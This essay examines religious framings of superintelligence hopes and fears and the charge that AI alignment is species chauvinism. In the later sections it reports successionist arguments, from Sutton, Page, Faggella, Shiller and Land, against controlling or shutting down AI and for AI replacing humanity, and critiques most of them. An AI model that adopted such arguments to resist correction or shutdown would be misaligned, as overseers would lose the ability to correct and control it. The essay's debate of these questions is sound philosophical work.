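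Apocalyptic believers think that the present age is corrupt and that God will soon end it abruptly and transform the world, on a schedule that people can't change. The gnostics of the first centuries AD thought that the world was a prison and that the soul could escape it through *gnosis*, Greek for knowledge. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin extended the term "gnostic" to modern people who believe they know how to bring about salvation inside history by their own efforts, instead of waiting for God as apocalyptic believers can.

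### Voegelin and salvation inside history

Voegelin (1901–1985) was a German-born scholar who fled Vienna in 1938 to escape the Nazis. He wanted to understand the mass movements that had taken over Europe, and he gave his best-known explanation in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). VoegelinView's *Gnosticism* reprints the central passage, which argues roughly as follows:

1. Christians believe that life has a goal, the vision of God, which lies outside history. People can move towards it in this world but can't reach it here.
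2. Modern thinkers moved this goal into history. Some, like Diderot, kept only the movement and believed in progress without a clear end. Others kept only the perfection and imagined a world without war or want, with little idea of how to get there. Marx kept both, and expected a revolution to change human nature.
3. This is a fallacy, because nobody can know the course of history as a whole.
4. Intelligent people committed the fallacy for seven centuries, so it must have given them something they wanted. Voegelin thought it gave them certainty about what history means and about their own place in it.
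5. They wanted certainty because Christian faith offers so little of it. He called uncertainty "the very essence of Christianity", and thought many people couldn't bear it.

Voegelin called the second step the "immanentization of the Christian eschaton", where the eschaton is the final state of things. The American conservative William F. Buckley apparently turned this into the joke slogan "Don't immanentize the eschaton", according to Public Discourse (2025).

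The word "gnostic" was probably a poor choice, though Voegelin's point about certainty doesn't depend on it. He took his picture of the ancient gnostics mostly from a 1934 book by Hans Jonas, when few gnostic writings were available. Unlike Marx, who wanted to change the world, those gnostics wanted to leave it. In a later conversation that VoegelinView also reprints, Voegelin said he had paid "perhaps undue attention to gnosticism" and that the apocalyptic tradition mattered just as much.

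### Geraci and the roboticists

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, came across the apocalyptic pattern in robotics, which he had chosen as the science for his doctoral dissertation because he thought robots were cool. In the 2026 podcast *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he recalls that the roboticists' books turned out to be "the most religious things I had read."

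In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the world, desire for a new heavenly world, and purified bodies to live in there. His ancient sources include 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. His main modern sources, as he explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), are four popular science books: the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

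The parallels with religious hope are close. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. They expect machines to overtake human intelligence soon, and people to copy their minds into machines and live for ever. They also expect powerful computers to simulate the dead so precisely that the copies count as the people themselves. Eventually, they predict, minds will spread through the universe and turn it into one enormous thinking computer. Both rely on evolution, in place of the God of the Bible, to guarantee this future.

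Geraci also spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Moravec wouldn't meet him, and wrote that he was "too busy making it happen" to talk. Geraci's 2010 book argues that apocalyptic promises helped robotics attract public and private money. It also covers users of the virtual world Second Life, some of whom had adopted these ideas as a worldview, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council.

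Geraci uses Japan as a comparison. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed a ritual and workers brought flowers. Some people prayed to a golden automaton built for the emperor's accession celebrations in 1928. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, though only in the sense that everything does. These people included robots in a world they already considered sacred, and didn't need robots to bring a new one. Geraci concludes that a culture's religion affects how its people receive a technology. This seems right, although a few popular books are a small sample of what Western engineers believed. Even the Western writers he studied differed, since Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

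The writers Geraci discusses also worried very little about alignment. Moravec thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly", so manufacturers would soon stop making it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to think that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous unless someone first solved the very hard problem of aligning it, so we can't assume that a description of Moravec also fits them.

### Where the patterns fit

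Anyone who reads ideas about superintelligence as apocalyptic or gnostic has to check the comparison one feature at a time, and separately for the hope for a benevolent superintelligence and the fear of a hostile one. Many writers express both.

| Feature | The hope | The fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Apocalyptic:* the present age is corrupt | Partly fits: the complaint is about disease, death and ruinous competition, not sin | Poor fit: the present world is what people want to save |
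| A sudden break is near | Often fits | Often fits |
| The outcome is fixed in advance | Fits Kurzweil but not Yudkowsky | Doesn't fit anyone who thinks a halt would work |
| A transformed world follows, with new bodies | The new world fits; new bodies are optional | Doesn't fit: the change leaves nobody better off |
| *Gnostic:* the world is badly organised | Fits | Partly fits: nature doesn't care what happens to us |
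| People can save themselves inside history | Fits well | Weak fit: they can avert a disaster, which is less than salvation |
| Some people possess the saving knowledge | Poor fit: nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence | Partly fits: a few people think they see what others miss |

People can expect a sudden break for ordinary reasons, even though this expectation looks the most apocalyptic because it appears in both columns. In 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, correctly warned, based on their calculations, that a single uranium bomb could probably destroy the centre of a big city. The followers of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot, instead relied on their reading of scripture when they expected the Antichrist in 1260. A forecast about AI resembles the physicists' warning if its author would change it when the measurements changed.

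The largest difference between religious apocalypse and writing on AI risk is that writers on AI risk don't guarantee a good ending. In the Book of Revelation, the faithful suffer terribly, but God wins and makes it up to them. In writing on AI risk, if the builders get alignment wrong, good and bad people die together and nobody compensates them. In the Noema essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse from extinction on these grounds. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas after extinction the universe carries on without one. He thinks the idea of extinction is distinctly modern.

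The gnostic pattern fits the hope better in some respects. Yudkowsky, who wished to "remake the pattern of a world" that had let his brother die, and Scott Alexander, who wished for a Gardener over the universe, both find the fault in how the world works and look to people to correct it. But a gnostic already has the answer, and Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) because he doubted that he or anyone else did. Gnosis was also supposed to redeem whoever possessed it, whereas a proof that an AI will keep its goals would redeem nobody, and any competent mathematician could check it. The pattern does fit the picture of a small group who believe they understand the danger and should act for everyone, which Pope Leo objected to without mentioning gnostics.

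Voegelin later preferred to call such projects magic, by which he meant trying to achieve something that the structure of reality rules out. His examples were jumping out of a window in order to fly upwards, and changing human nature through a dictatorship of the proletariat. This definition makes it hard to use Voegelin against a superintelligence that works. Flying in an aeroplane isn't magic in this sense, and if an aligned machine ended cancer, the structure of reality evidently didn't rule that out either. His charge would then apply only to people who had expected the machine to provide things it still couldn't, such as a final meaning for history.

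### Moynihan on aligned AI as the end of history

According to Moynihan, some people concerned with AI risk hope that an aligned AI would solve the riddle of existence, or at least end disagreement. He compares this hope to the Christian expectation of a thousand happy years on earth after ordinary history has ended.

Moynihan also traces the fear of an unaligned machine to a medieval argument about God. Theologians such as William of Ockham worried that a God whose goodness and actions people could predict wouldn't be free. So they distinguished God's absolute power, everything he could do, from his ordered power, what he has chosen to do. Moynihan likens this to the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. It also fits Sparrow's complaint fairly well, since people under a friendly AI would rely on its ordered power while its absolute power remained unchanged.

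Some of Moynihan's other parallels are looser. He notes that the Greek words for "perfect", "end" and "die" are related, and that Christians have long disagreed about whether to hasten perfection or delay it. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a medieval movement, thought they could become godlike by abandoning moral restraint, and Moynihan calls them the "spiritual accelerationists" of their day. These comparisons are entertaining, but in almost any dispute about a new technology, some people want to go faster and others want to slow down.

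His criticism of the hope is more useful. He argues that history will continue as long as anyone is reasoning, because reasoning means correcting mistakes, and that a value nobody could revise wouldn't be worth much. So he rejects alignment if it means permanently binding a machine to whatever people happen to value today. He wants to make the world "survivable rather than solved".

This is the same objection as the one to value lock-in, but drawn from the history of religion. It counts less against CEV, because people were supposed to be able to replace it. Moynihan also leaves room for the hope itself. He thinks people have to act as if a complete answer to existence were possible, or they'd have no reason to change their minds when shown they are wrong. He worries that people who believe the answer is close may act rashly to reach it.

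### A god that hates singletons

Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, uses religious language to attack the hope for alignment much more directly. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues first that no singleton could last, for three reasons:

- *Success changes what values mean.* Tivy thinks that Americans' idea of liberty was clear in the eighteenth century and has become confused partly because it succeeded. A machine that transformed the world quickly would outgrow its own concepts much faster.
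- *Large systems divide.* Armies, agencies and industries develop interests of their own even when they share the same ultimate values. An outside enemy can force them to cooperate, but a singleton has no outside enemy.
- *The mathematics is discouraging.* Yudkowsky's institute spent about twenty years looking for designs that would provably keep their goals, and kept running into theorems, such as Gödel's, that limit what a formal system can prove about itself. Tivy says that the institute has given up.

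The first reason is the strongest, though it affects good and bad values alike. The third proves less than he suggests, because a machine might keep its goals well enough without being able to prove that it will, just as a bridge can stand for centuries without such a proof.

All three reasons concern failure, so they would show at most that the builders were guilty of hubris as error. Tivy also makes a theological argument that might apply even if they succeeded. He holds that the process that made us, which he calls "Nature or Nature's God", is good because it produced everything we value. In his view, a singleton would be an "upstart demiurge" trying to overthrow it. In gnostic myth, the demiurge is the lesser god who made this faulty world, and the true God is outside it. Tivy reverses the story, placing the true God at work in this world and making the usurper the machine people would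 build to correct it.

But the same process produced smallpox. Tivy accepts war and death as part of its goodness, partly because they keep singletons from taking over, but that counts in their favour only for someone who already agrees that a singleton would be worse. His standard also gives no grounds for condemning a singleton that succeeds. He writes "Let reality be the judge", and a benevolent singleton that lasted for a million years would seem to pass that test.

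His conclusion would also appal most people who make the charge of hubris. He thinks that any working artificial general intelligence will cause human extinction, and that people should accept that their descendants will replace them, though he would slow the process down.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, turned the apocalyptic charge against people who want to restrain AI. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes the lectures from recordings.

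Thiel told his audience that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", because he thinks they argue for a world government that would stop science. He reasons that people who constantly hear about Armageddon will accept any power that promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He expects them to set up a supreme state to protect themselves, which the Antichrist will use to take over the world.

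Thiel's warning is partly reasonable, because a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors, and whoever controlled them could abuse the position. But governments banned biological weapons by treaty in the 1970s without merging into one state. Yudkowsky wants to halt the most advanced AI work, not all science. Thiel's description fits Bostrom a little better, since Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, but Bostrom is hardly a Luddite.

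Thiel's argument would apply more naturally to an aligned superintelligence than to the people he named. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which he and Sam Wolfe published in First Things in 2026, draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI's beliefs about the end of the world, and mentions AI only in a list of dangers that young people fear. But Solovyov's Antichrist could almost be a benevolent singleton. He says that "Christ brought the sword" but that he will bring peace, and he writes a bestseller, *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, that solves every problem and pleases everyone.

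*Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) retells the ending of Solovyov's story, in which the emperor offers each branch of Christianity what it has always wanted, and most Christians accept. Then an old monk, Elder John, asks him what he believes about Christ, and he can't answer. For Solovyov, the emperor's gifts don't excuse his hubris in taking a place that belongs to someone else. But the story makes the emperor easier to reject, because the Christians who refuse his offer become martyrs. A truly benevolent ruler would have let Elder John go home, and the story gives a non-Christian little reason to object to such a ruler.

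Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose companies benefit from light regulation. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that it is wrong. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that once someone has called a rule's supporters servants of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether the rule is good.

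The theory also gives little practical guidance. Thiel borrows Paul's idea of a *katechon*, a force that holds the Antichrist back, and he told his audience that the United States was the natural candidate for both *katechon* and Antichrist. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what the restraining force is, so readers can identify it as they like. Biblical images are similarly flexible. Ng used Babel against people who build superintelligence, Tivy uses it against people who want to align one, and Thiel uses the Antichrist against people who want to stop building it.

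### Ancestry and truth

The usual reply to these comparisons is that a belief's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers accepted it after they found the radiation such a beginning would have left behind, and Lemaître's religion had no bearing on the measurement. Geraci likewise leaves open whether Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions are accurate, and Moynihan insists that the religious echoes don't make the dangers of AI less real.

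A belief's ancestry matters if it shows that people would hold the belief whatever the evidence. Yudkowsky's history counts against this in his case. In 1996 he wanted humanity to reach superintelligence as fast as possible, but by about 2003, as Palladium recounts, he had decided that the likely result was extinction. A critic could say that he had only exchanged heaven for hell, but someone who believed mainly because he needed to be rescued would probably have kept expecting superintelligence to rescue him.

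A second reply is that the ancestry is less simple than critics suppose. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is Christian hope in secular form, and that modern people have no right to it once they give up the religion. Hans Blumenberg answered him in 1964. As Moynihan explains, Blumenberg thought the idea of progress arose because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. People began to see history as something they made themselves, through discoveries that built on one another. But Christianity had taught them to expect an explanation of what history as a whole is for, and when the religious explanation lost its hold, they used progress instead. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation". He considered progress a legitimate idea that people had used to explain more than it could.

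Superintelligence does not fit neatly into Blumenberg's distinction between progress and apocalyptic hope. Ordinary progress is gradual, while an AI that rapidly improved itself would be a sudden break, closer to what apocalyptic believers expected. But the break would still come from human work within history, and people could investigate its causes. The distinction also helps to separate different hopes for superintelligence. The hope that it could design better vaccines is a hope for progress and can be tested by experiment, whereas people who expect it to tell us what we are for want it to do what religion used to do.

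### Motive and certainty

These replies do not remove the critics' warning about why people want superintelligence and how sure they are of it. Geraci thinks the apocalyptic story about technology was "a deeply, profoundly hopeful story", which people told after two world wars had shown them how destructive technology could be. That hope is not shameful. But a seventy-year-old laboratory director who expects a superintelligence to cure ageing has a strong personal reason to finish it within ten years, even if waiting thirty would be much safer for everyone else. The people who oversee such a director could ask what test result would make the director stop, and should worry if nobody has an answer.

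The warning about certainty comes from Voegelin. Certainty makes value lock-in more likely, because people who are sure they have the final answer will see little harm in making it permanent. An aligned superintelligence might also create that certainty, because people could ask it what history means and stop wondering. Voegelin would have thought that a loss even if the answers were good, since he believed that living with uncertainty was part of faith. A secular reader needn't agree, and some uncertainty, such as uncertainty about what causes malaria, isn't worth keeping.

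Certainty about the future does a different kind of harm by giving engineers an excuse not to ask whether to build superintelligence at all. Kurzweil thinks a law of accelerating returns will bring superintelligence whatever anyone prefers, and Tivy thinks reality will overthrow any attempt to control it. If either is right, a particular engineer's decision hardly matters.

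## The charge that alignment is species chauvinism

Elon Musk says Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "specieist" for worrying about what AI might do to people. Musk told the story to a jury in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because of the insult.

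The story flatters Musk, and accounts disagree about when the quarrel happened. International Business Times' *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans* follows The New York Times in placing it at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, while Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* gives the date from Musk's biographer, 2013. But Musk isn't the only source for Page's opinion. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* cites the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which Page calls digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thinks restraining it would be wrong. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense".

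The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for the habit of giving an animal's suffering less weight merely because the animal isn't human. Page's complaint extends the idea to machines, roughly like this:

1. A being matters because of its mind, whatever its species or material.
2. Artificial minds could one day equal or exceed ours.
3. It is wrong to subordinate a mind because of its species or material.
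4. So it would be wrong to keep a superintelligence subject to human values.

On this view, alignment is hubris because it makes the values of one primate species the standard for every later mind. The better alignment works, the less likely the machine is to move beyond those values. The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4, because people may want a machine to share their values for reasons unrelated to species.

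Some people who accept the argument go on to adopt successionism, the view that it is acceptable or good for AI minds to replace humanity. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes successionists, who want something to take our place, from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who would like our species to disappear and leave no creatures like us behind. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told The Wall Street Journal that few people hold the successionist view but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". His evidence was anecdotal, drawn from conversations at conferences and dinners.

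### Mind children

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose hopes Geraci compared with early apocalyptic belief, supplied the image that many later successionists use. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that people pass on both genes and culture, and that culture now changes far faster. A baby born today has much the same genes as a Stone Age baby but will learn completely different things. He thought machines could carry the culture without the genes. Moravec compared people to the clay in a theory by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought that life began as clay crystals. In that theory, the crystals used carbon molecules as aids until the molecules could copy themselves without the clay.

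In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec wrote that we should give our mind children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought we could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, with tame superintelligences looking after us for a while.

Moravec's image of robots as our children is attractive because most parents hope their children will outlive them. But parents can usually recognise something of themselves in how their children live, and Moravec took for granted that the same would be true of the robots. He was assuming that a kind of alignment would happen by itself. If it didn't, people would be leaving the world to machines in which they recognised nothing of themselves.

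The arrival of something more advanced also doesn't mean it will replace what came before. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, points out that organisms that breathe oxygen didn't wipe out the ones that don't, and that birds prospered alongside mammals. He is right that evolution doesn't require extinction. But microbes that can't tolerate oxygen now live mostly in places like deep mud and animals' guts, so avoiding extinction wouldn't by itself guarantee people the future they hope for.

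### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent scientist to argue openly for succession. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward and error. Jacobin quotes him as saying in 2023 that "we should not resist succession." In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession, to AI or to people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable:

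1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The first reason is true but may not be enough to make succession inevitable, since governments that agreed on little else agreed in the 1980s to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth reason describes people's relations with chimpanzees better than their relations with one another, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be bad. Sutton grants this and says that some forms of succession would be better than others.

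Sutton argues for welcoming designed beings by asking people to "take the point of view of the universe". He sees these beings as the fourth great stage in its history, after dust, stars, and life. People can have children without knowing how intelligence works, but designed minds could understand themselves and so change themselves much faster. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he recommends greeting this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

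However, the universe has no point of view. Sutton ranks the stages by understanding, novelty and intelligence, which he and many other scientists admire. A Benedictine monk or a dairy farmer might rank them differently. So Sutton, too, judges later minds by values that some humans happen to hold, which is what he criticises alignment researchers for doing.

Sutton's objection to control is more persuasive. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a Toronto conference in 2023, spoke of the arrogance of presuming that human goals are the best ones and said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He didn't want freedom for every system, and excluded self-driving cars. He later asked a Wall Street Journal writer whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*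 (2025), he said in Singapore that year that many calls for safety are "really calls for centralised control". He would rather change the world AIs live in so that they find it rational to cooperate.

Patel answered with the same family comparison. He said that parents go too far when they plan for their son to be president and their daughter to run Intel, but not when they teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

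Upbringing is a poor comparison for permanent obedience, so Sutton's complaint still applies to an AI that could never question its instructions. The comparison also fits Sutton's own designs less well than one might expect. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes his aim of building a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from experience. At the start, such a mind would have inherited far less from humans than a chatbot trained on their writing.

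### Worthy successors and better lives

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks only some successors to humanity would be good enough. He defines a *worthy successor* as an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. In his invitation to a June 2025 symposium in San Francisco, he said he did not mean AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity", according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

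Faggella requires two things of a worthy successor. It must be conscious, so a machine that answered every question but felt nothing would not qualify. It must also have what he calls *autopoiesis*, the ability to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience and value, which rules out a machine that filled the galaxy with copies of a single pleasant experience. He compares life to a flame and humanity to one torch that carries it. He thinks nobody knows how to build a worthy successor yet, and has said that he would rather slow AI down than rush to build an unworthy one.

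The word "prefer" makes this idea hard to combine with the charge of chauvinism. If people should hand over the future only to a mind they would gladly choose, then human judgment is still the test. Faggella's successor would be aligned with what people value most, though perhaps not with their interest in surviving. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could even produce it. If people would want to make way for something better once they knew more, a machine that followed their extrapolated wishes would help them do so.

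Most people would not choose this today. At a second symposium, in New York, former congressman Brad Carson told guests he wanted AI to be a tool that lets people flourish. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls this "a normal thing to say in most circles", and Faggella told Carson that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

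The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is the most careful academic defence of successionism. Shiller argued that if we can make the world much better for future generations with a fairly small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. We may become able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, including a capacity for much better lives than ours. If so, he concluded, we should arrange our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. This would not require killing anyone, since a generation could choose not to have children.

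To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the earth can support either ten billion people whose lives are worth 5 units each, or ten billion artificial beings whose lives are worth 50 each. The next generation would be worth 50 billion units if human and 500 billion if artificial. If each of the eight billion people now alive loses 2 units by being childless, the total loss is 16 billion, far less than the 450 billion gained by replacement.

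The calculation changes if it is uncertain whether the artificial beings feel anything. If the probability that they do is *p*, their generation has an expected value of 500*p* billion. Replacement has the higher expected value when 500*p* is more than 50 + 16, which means *p* is above about 13%. Someone who maximised expected value could therefore end the human race even if the artificial beings probably felt nothing. Jonas ruled out this sort of bet. A reader who also finds it appalling has to reject some part of the method, perhaps the assumption that future lives are interchangeable containers of well-being, or that a large enough gain can justify any risk.

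### Fear of AI as fear of the other

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI are "othering" it, meaning they see it as an alien group and so expect the worst of it. In a passage that Ćirković quotes with approval, Hanson writes that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Natural selection is a poor guide here because it works on copies of genes, which AIs won't carry, and because nobody is obliged to want what it favours. For example, a man who uses contraception has made an evolutionary mistake in Hanson's sense, but he may be very happy with his choice.

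Hanson's better argument compares AIs with future human beings. He expects AIs to think roughly as we do, because companies will design them for jobs that people used to fill, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain us. He doesn't expect them to unite against humanity. Intelligent people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a team. Human values will also keep changing even without AI. If people ten generations from now would seem as strange to us as AIs do, he sees no good reason to fear only the AIs.

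Carlsmith examines this accusation in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* and rejects much of it. He agrees that people have often mistaken the merely different for the dangerous. But some differences are dangerous, such as a neighbour's desire to murder people, and tolerance doesn't require ignoring them. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will share human values because they will fit into the human economy. An accountant can do excellent work for years while planning to rob the firm. Laws might also fail to hold once AIs had most of the power to enforce or ignore them.

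Carlsmith takes the comparison with future people more seriously, and finds that it leads to a conclusion Hanson wouldn't want. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, he would have welcomed its abolition on reflection. But Hanson doubts that reason has much to do with how values change, and seems to think that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by us even if they understood us fully. If our descendants would horrify us in the same way, their world would be a bad one by our standards, which looks like a reason to influence them more. Carlsmith is uneasy about that conclusion. He credits Hanson with noticing that trying to settle the values of AIs resembles trying to settle the values of our great-grandchildren, which few people think they have a right to do.

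### Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

The charge of chauvinism often assumes that a greater mind would have better aims. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. If the thesis is right, a superintelligence might surpass us only in ability, and people could refuse to put it in charge without being chauvinists.

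Nick Land, a British philosopher who celebrates the acceleration of technology, rejects the thesis. He starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's observation that nearly any goal, whether making paperclips or finding cures, will lead a capable agent to seek survival, resources and greater intelligence as means to it. Land claims that every final value nature has produced is an exaggerated form of a useful means. He also argues that a machine devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that keeps stopping to make paperclips, so the only goal that lasts is intelligence improving itself. He regards the wish to bind such a mind to human purposes as mere fear on behalf of our species.

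Defenders of the thesis already accept Omohundro's observation. Someone saving to visit her sister in Peru wants money for the trip, and getting richer doesn't make her stop wanting to see her sister. Land's argument from competition is stronger, because a machine that devotes resources to its attachments might well lose to one that has none. But it doesn't follow that the winner ought to win. The argument also assumes that there are rivals, and a singleton would have none.

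Land's position is also hard to use against a machine whose alignment has succeeded. If no superintelligence can keep human goals, alignment fails, and its supporters are at most mistaken. If one can, Land is left with only his preference for intelligence over everything else that people care about. He is unusually frank that this preference involves wanting the merciless culling of the unfit to continue, because he thinks it produced everything valuable.

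The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle the matter in favour of alignment either, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. A machine that had learned from human writing might turn out decent without being forced to, and tight control would then be harder to justify.

### Posthumanists who want no successor

Academic posthumanists also question whether human beings belong at the centre of everything, but they mostly came to the question through feminism, literature and continental philosophy, and they aren't asking for humans to be replaced. Rosi Braidotti, in *The Posthuman* (2013), argues that the "Man" of European humanism never represented everyone. He was white, male, healthy and property-owning, and other people were judged inferior by comparison. She wants an ethics that includes animals and the living world, and she criticises an economy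 that turns all life into something to buy and sell. Someone who shares her position could fairly ask whose idea of a better-informed person the programmers of CEV would use. But a superintelligence that ranked minds and ruled the lesser ones would look to her much like the old "Man", because it would also treat others as inferior for falling short of a standard.

N. Katherine Hayles wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) partly in reaction to Moravec. She was astonished that he thought a person could be copied into a computer as though the body made no difference. She hoped for a posthumanism that would welcome information technology without "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality" and accept being finite as part of being human. Her complaint, which is closer to Pope Leo's view than to Page's, applies to successionists and to many builders of aligned superintelligence,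 since both groups imagine an intelligence that has mastered everything.

David Roden is closest to the successionists. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he defines posthumans as descendants of ours, biological or not, that have become independent of the human world and no longer serve its purposes. An AI that stayed aligned as a servant wouldn't count. He argues that we can't judge such beings in advance, because their lives might be too strange for our concepts. Since our own technology could produce them, we have an interest in understanding them, and we can do that only by making or becoming them. So he rejects the rule that we should avoid them as a precaution.

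Roden's argument shows that we would have something to learn, but curiosity doesn't usually justify a risk to other people. A biologist may not release a new virus in a city to find out how it spreads. But Roden doesn't claim that posthumans would be better than us, and someone who accepts his argument could experiment slowly and on a small scale.

### Humane values and human bodies

Supporters of alignment can reply to Page that he has confused a preference for humane values with a preference for human bodies. Someone who prefers humane values would rather live under a kind machine than a cruel man. Yudkowsky is happy to care about silicon minds, and Carlsmith says that the usual arguments about AI risk would work just as well if the dangerous agents were human. Patel made the same point to Sutton when he observed that the Nazis were human, and that people would still be alarmed to learn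 that the next generation would be Nazis.

Not every defender of humanity can use this reply. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that AI couldn't become a "digital species" with a rightful claim to lead the universe, because only a living nervous system allows a being to feel pain, joy and love, and so to understand what its actions do to others. Whether this preference for human biology is prejudice or a sensible distinction depends on whether machines could feel.

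Nobody knows whether machines could be conscious. Some scientists think that any system that processes information in the right way would be conscious, and others think that consciousness depends on being alive. If the second group is right, a universe full of brilliant machines might contain no experience. Bostrom called such a future a "Disneyland without children". Faggella's first criterion rules it out, but Page's appeal to evolution doesn't. Waiting would also be an easier mistake to correct than stepping aside. If humanity waits and machines turn out to be conscious, it can free them later, although it may have wronged many of them in the meantime. If it steps aside for machines that feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice the mistake or correct it.

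Consent is a further difficulty for successionists. A few hundred people at a symposium may prefer a successor, but eight billion others haven't been asked, and many of them have children they expect to grow old. Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which is hard to reconcile with the advice not to resist succession. He also said that most people have no influence over who controls atomic bombs. That is true, but it is a reason to give them more say. The objection from consent wouldn't apply to Shiller's proposal, however, if everyone freely chose to have no children. An opponent would then have to explain what was wrong with that choice.

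The charge depends on ranking beings by ability. Pope Leo rejects this ranking in *Magnifica humanitas*, holding that people have equal dignity whatever their abilities.

### Being nicer than the paperclipper

The replies so far justify people's refusal to be replaced, but they don't cover how people should treat artificial minds that share the world with them, where the charge of chauvinism has more force. In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, Carlsmith argues that some writers on AI risk sound too much like the machine they fear. If the future is only a contest over whose favourite pattern fills the galaxies, humans differ from Clippy only in which pattern they prefer.

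He imagines a group of people who appeared in the 1960s and love paperclips. They are kind, scrupulously honest and law-abiding, and they spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their gardens. Most of us would leave them alone, as we do stamp collectors. He then supposes that they also work harder and cooperate better than everyone else. They grow rich and numerous without cheating anybody, until it is clear that most of the resources of the future will become paperclips, though everyone else keeps a large and secure home.

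Carlsmith thinks this would be a terrible waste. But our complaint would be different from the one we have against a murderer, and it wouldn't justify the same response. People may use force against an AI that tries to kill them, as they may against a human attacker. If an AI merely wants other things and respects their rights, they may compete with it, argue with it and try to outvote it, but they have much less excuse for enslaving it or rewriting its mind.

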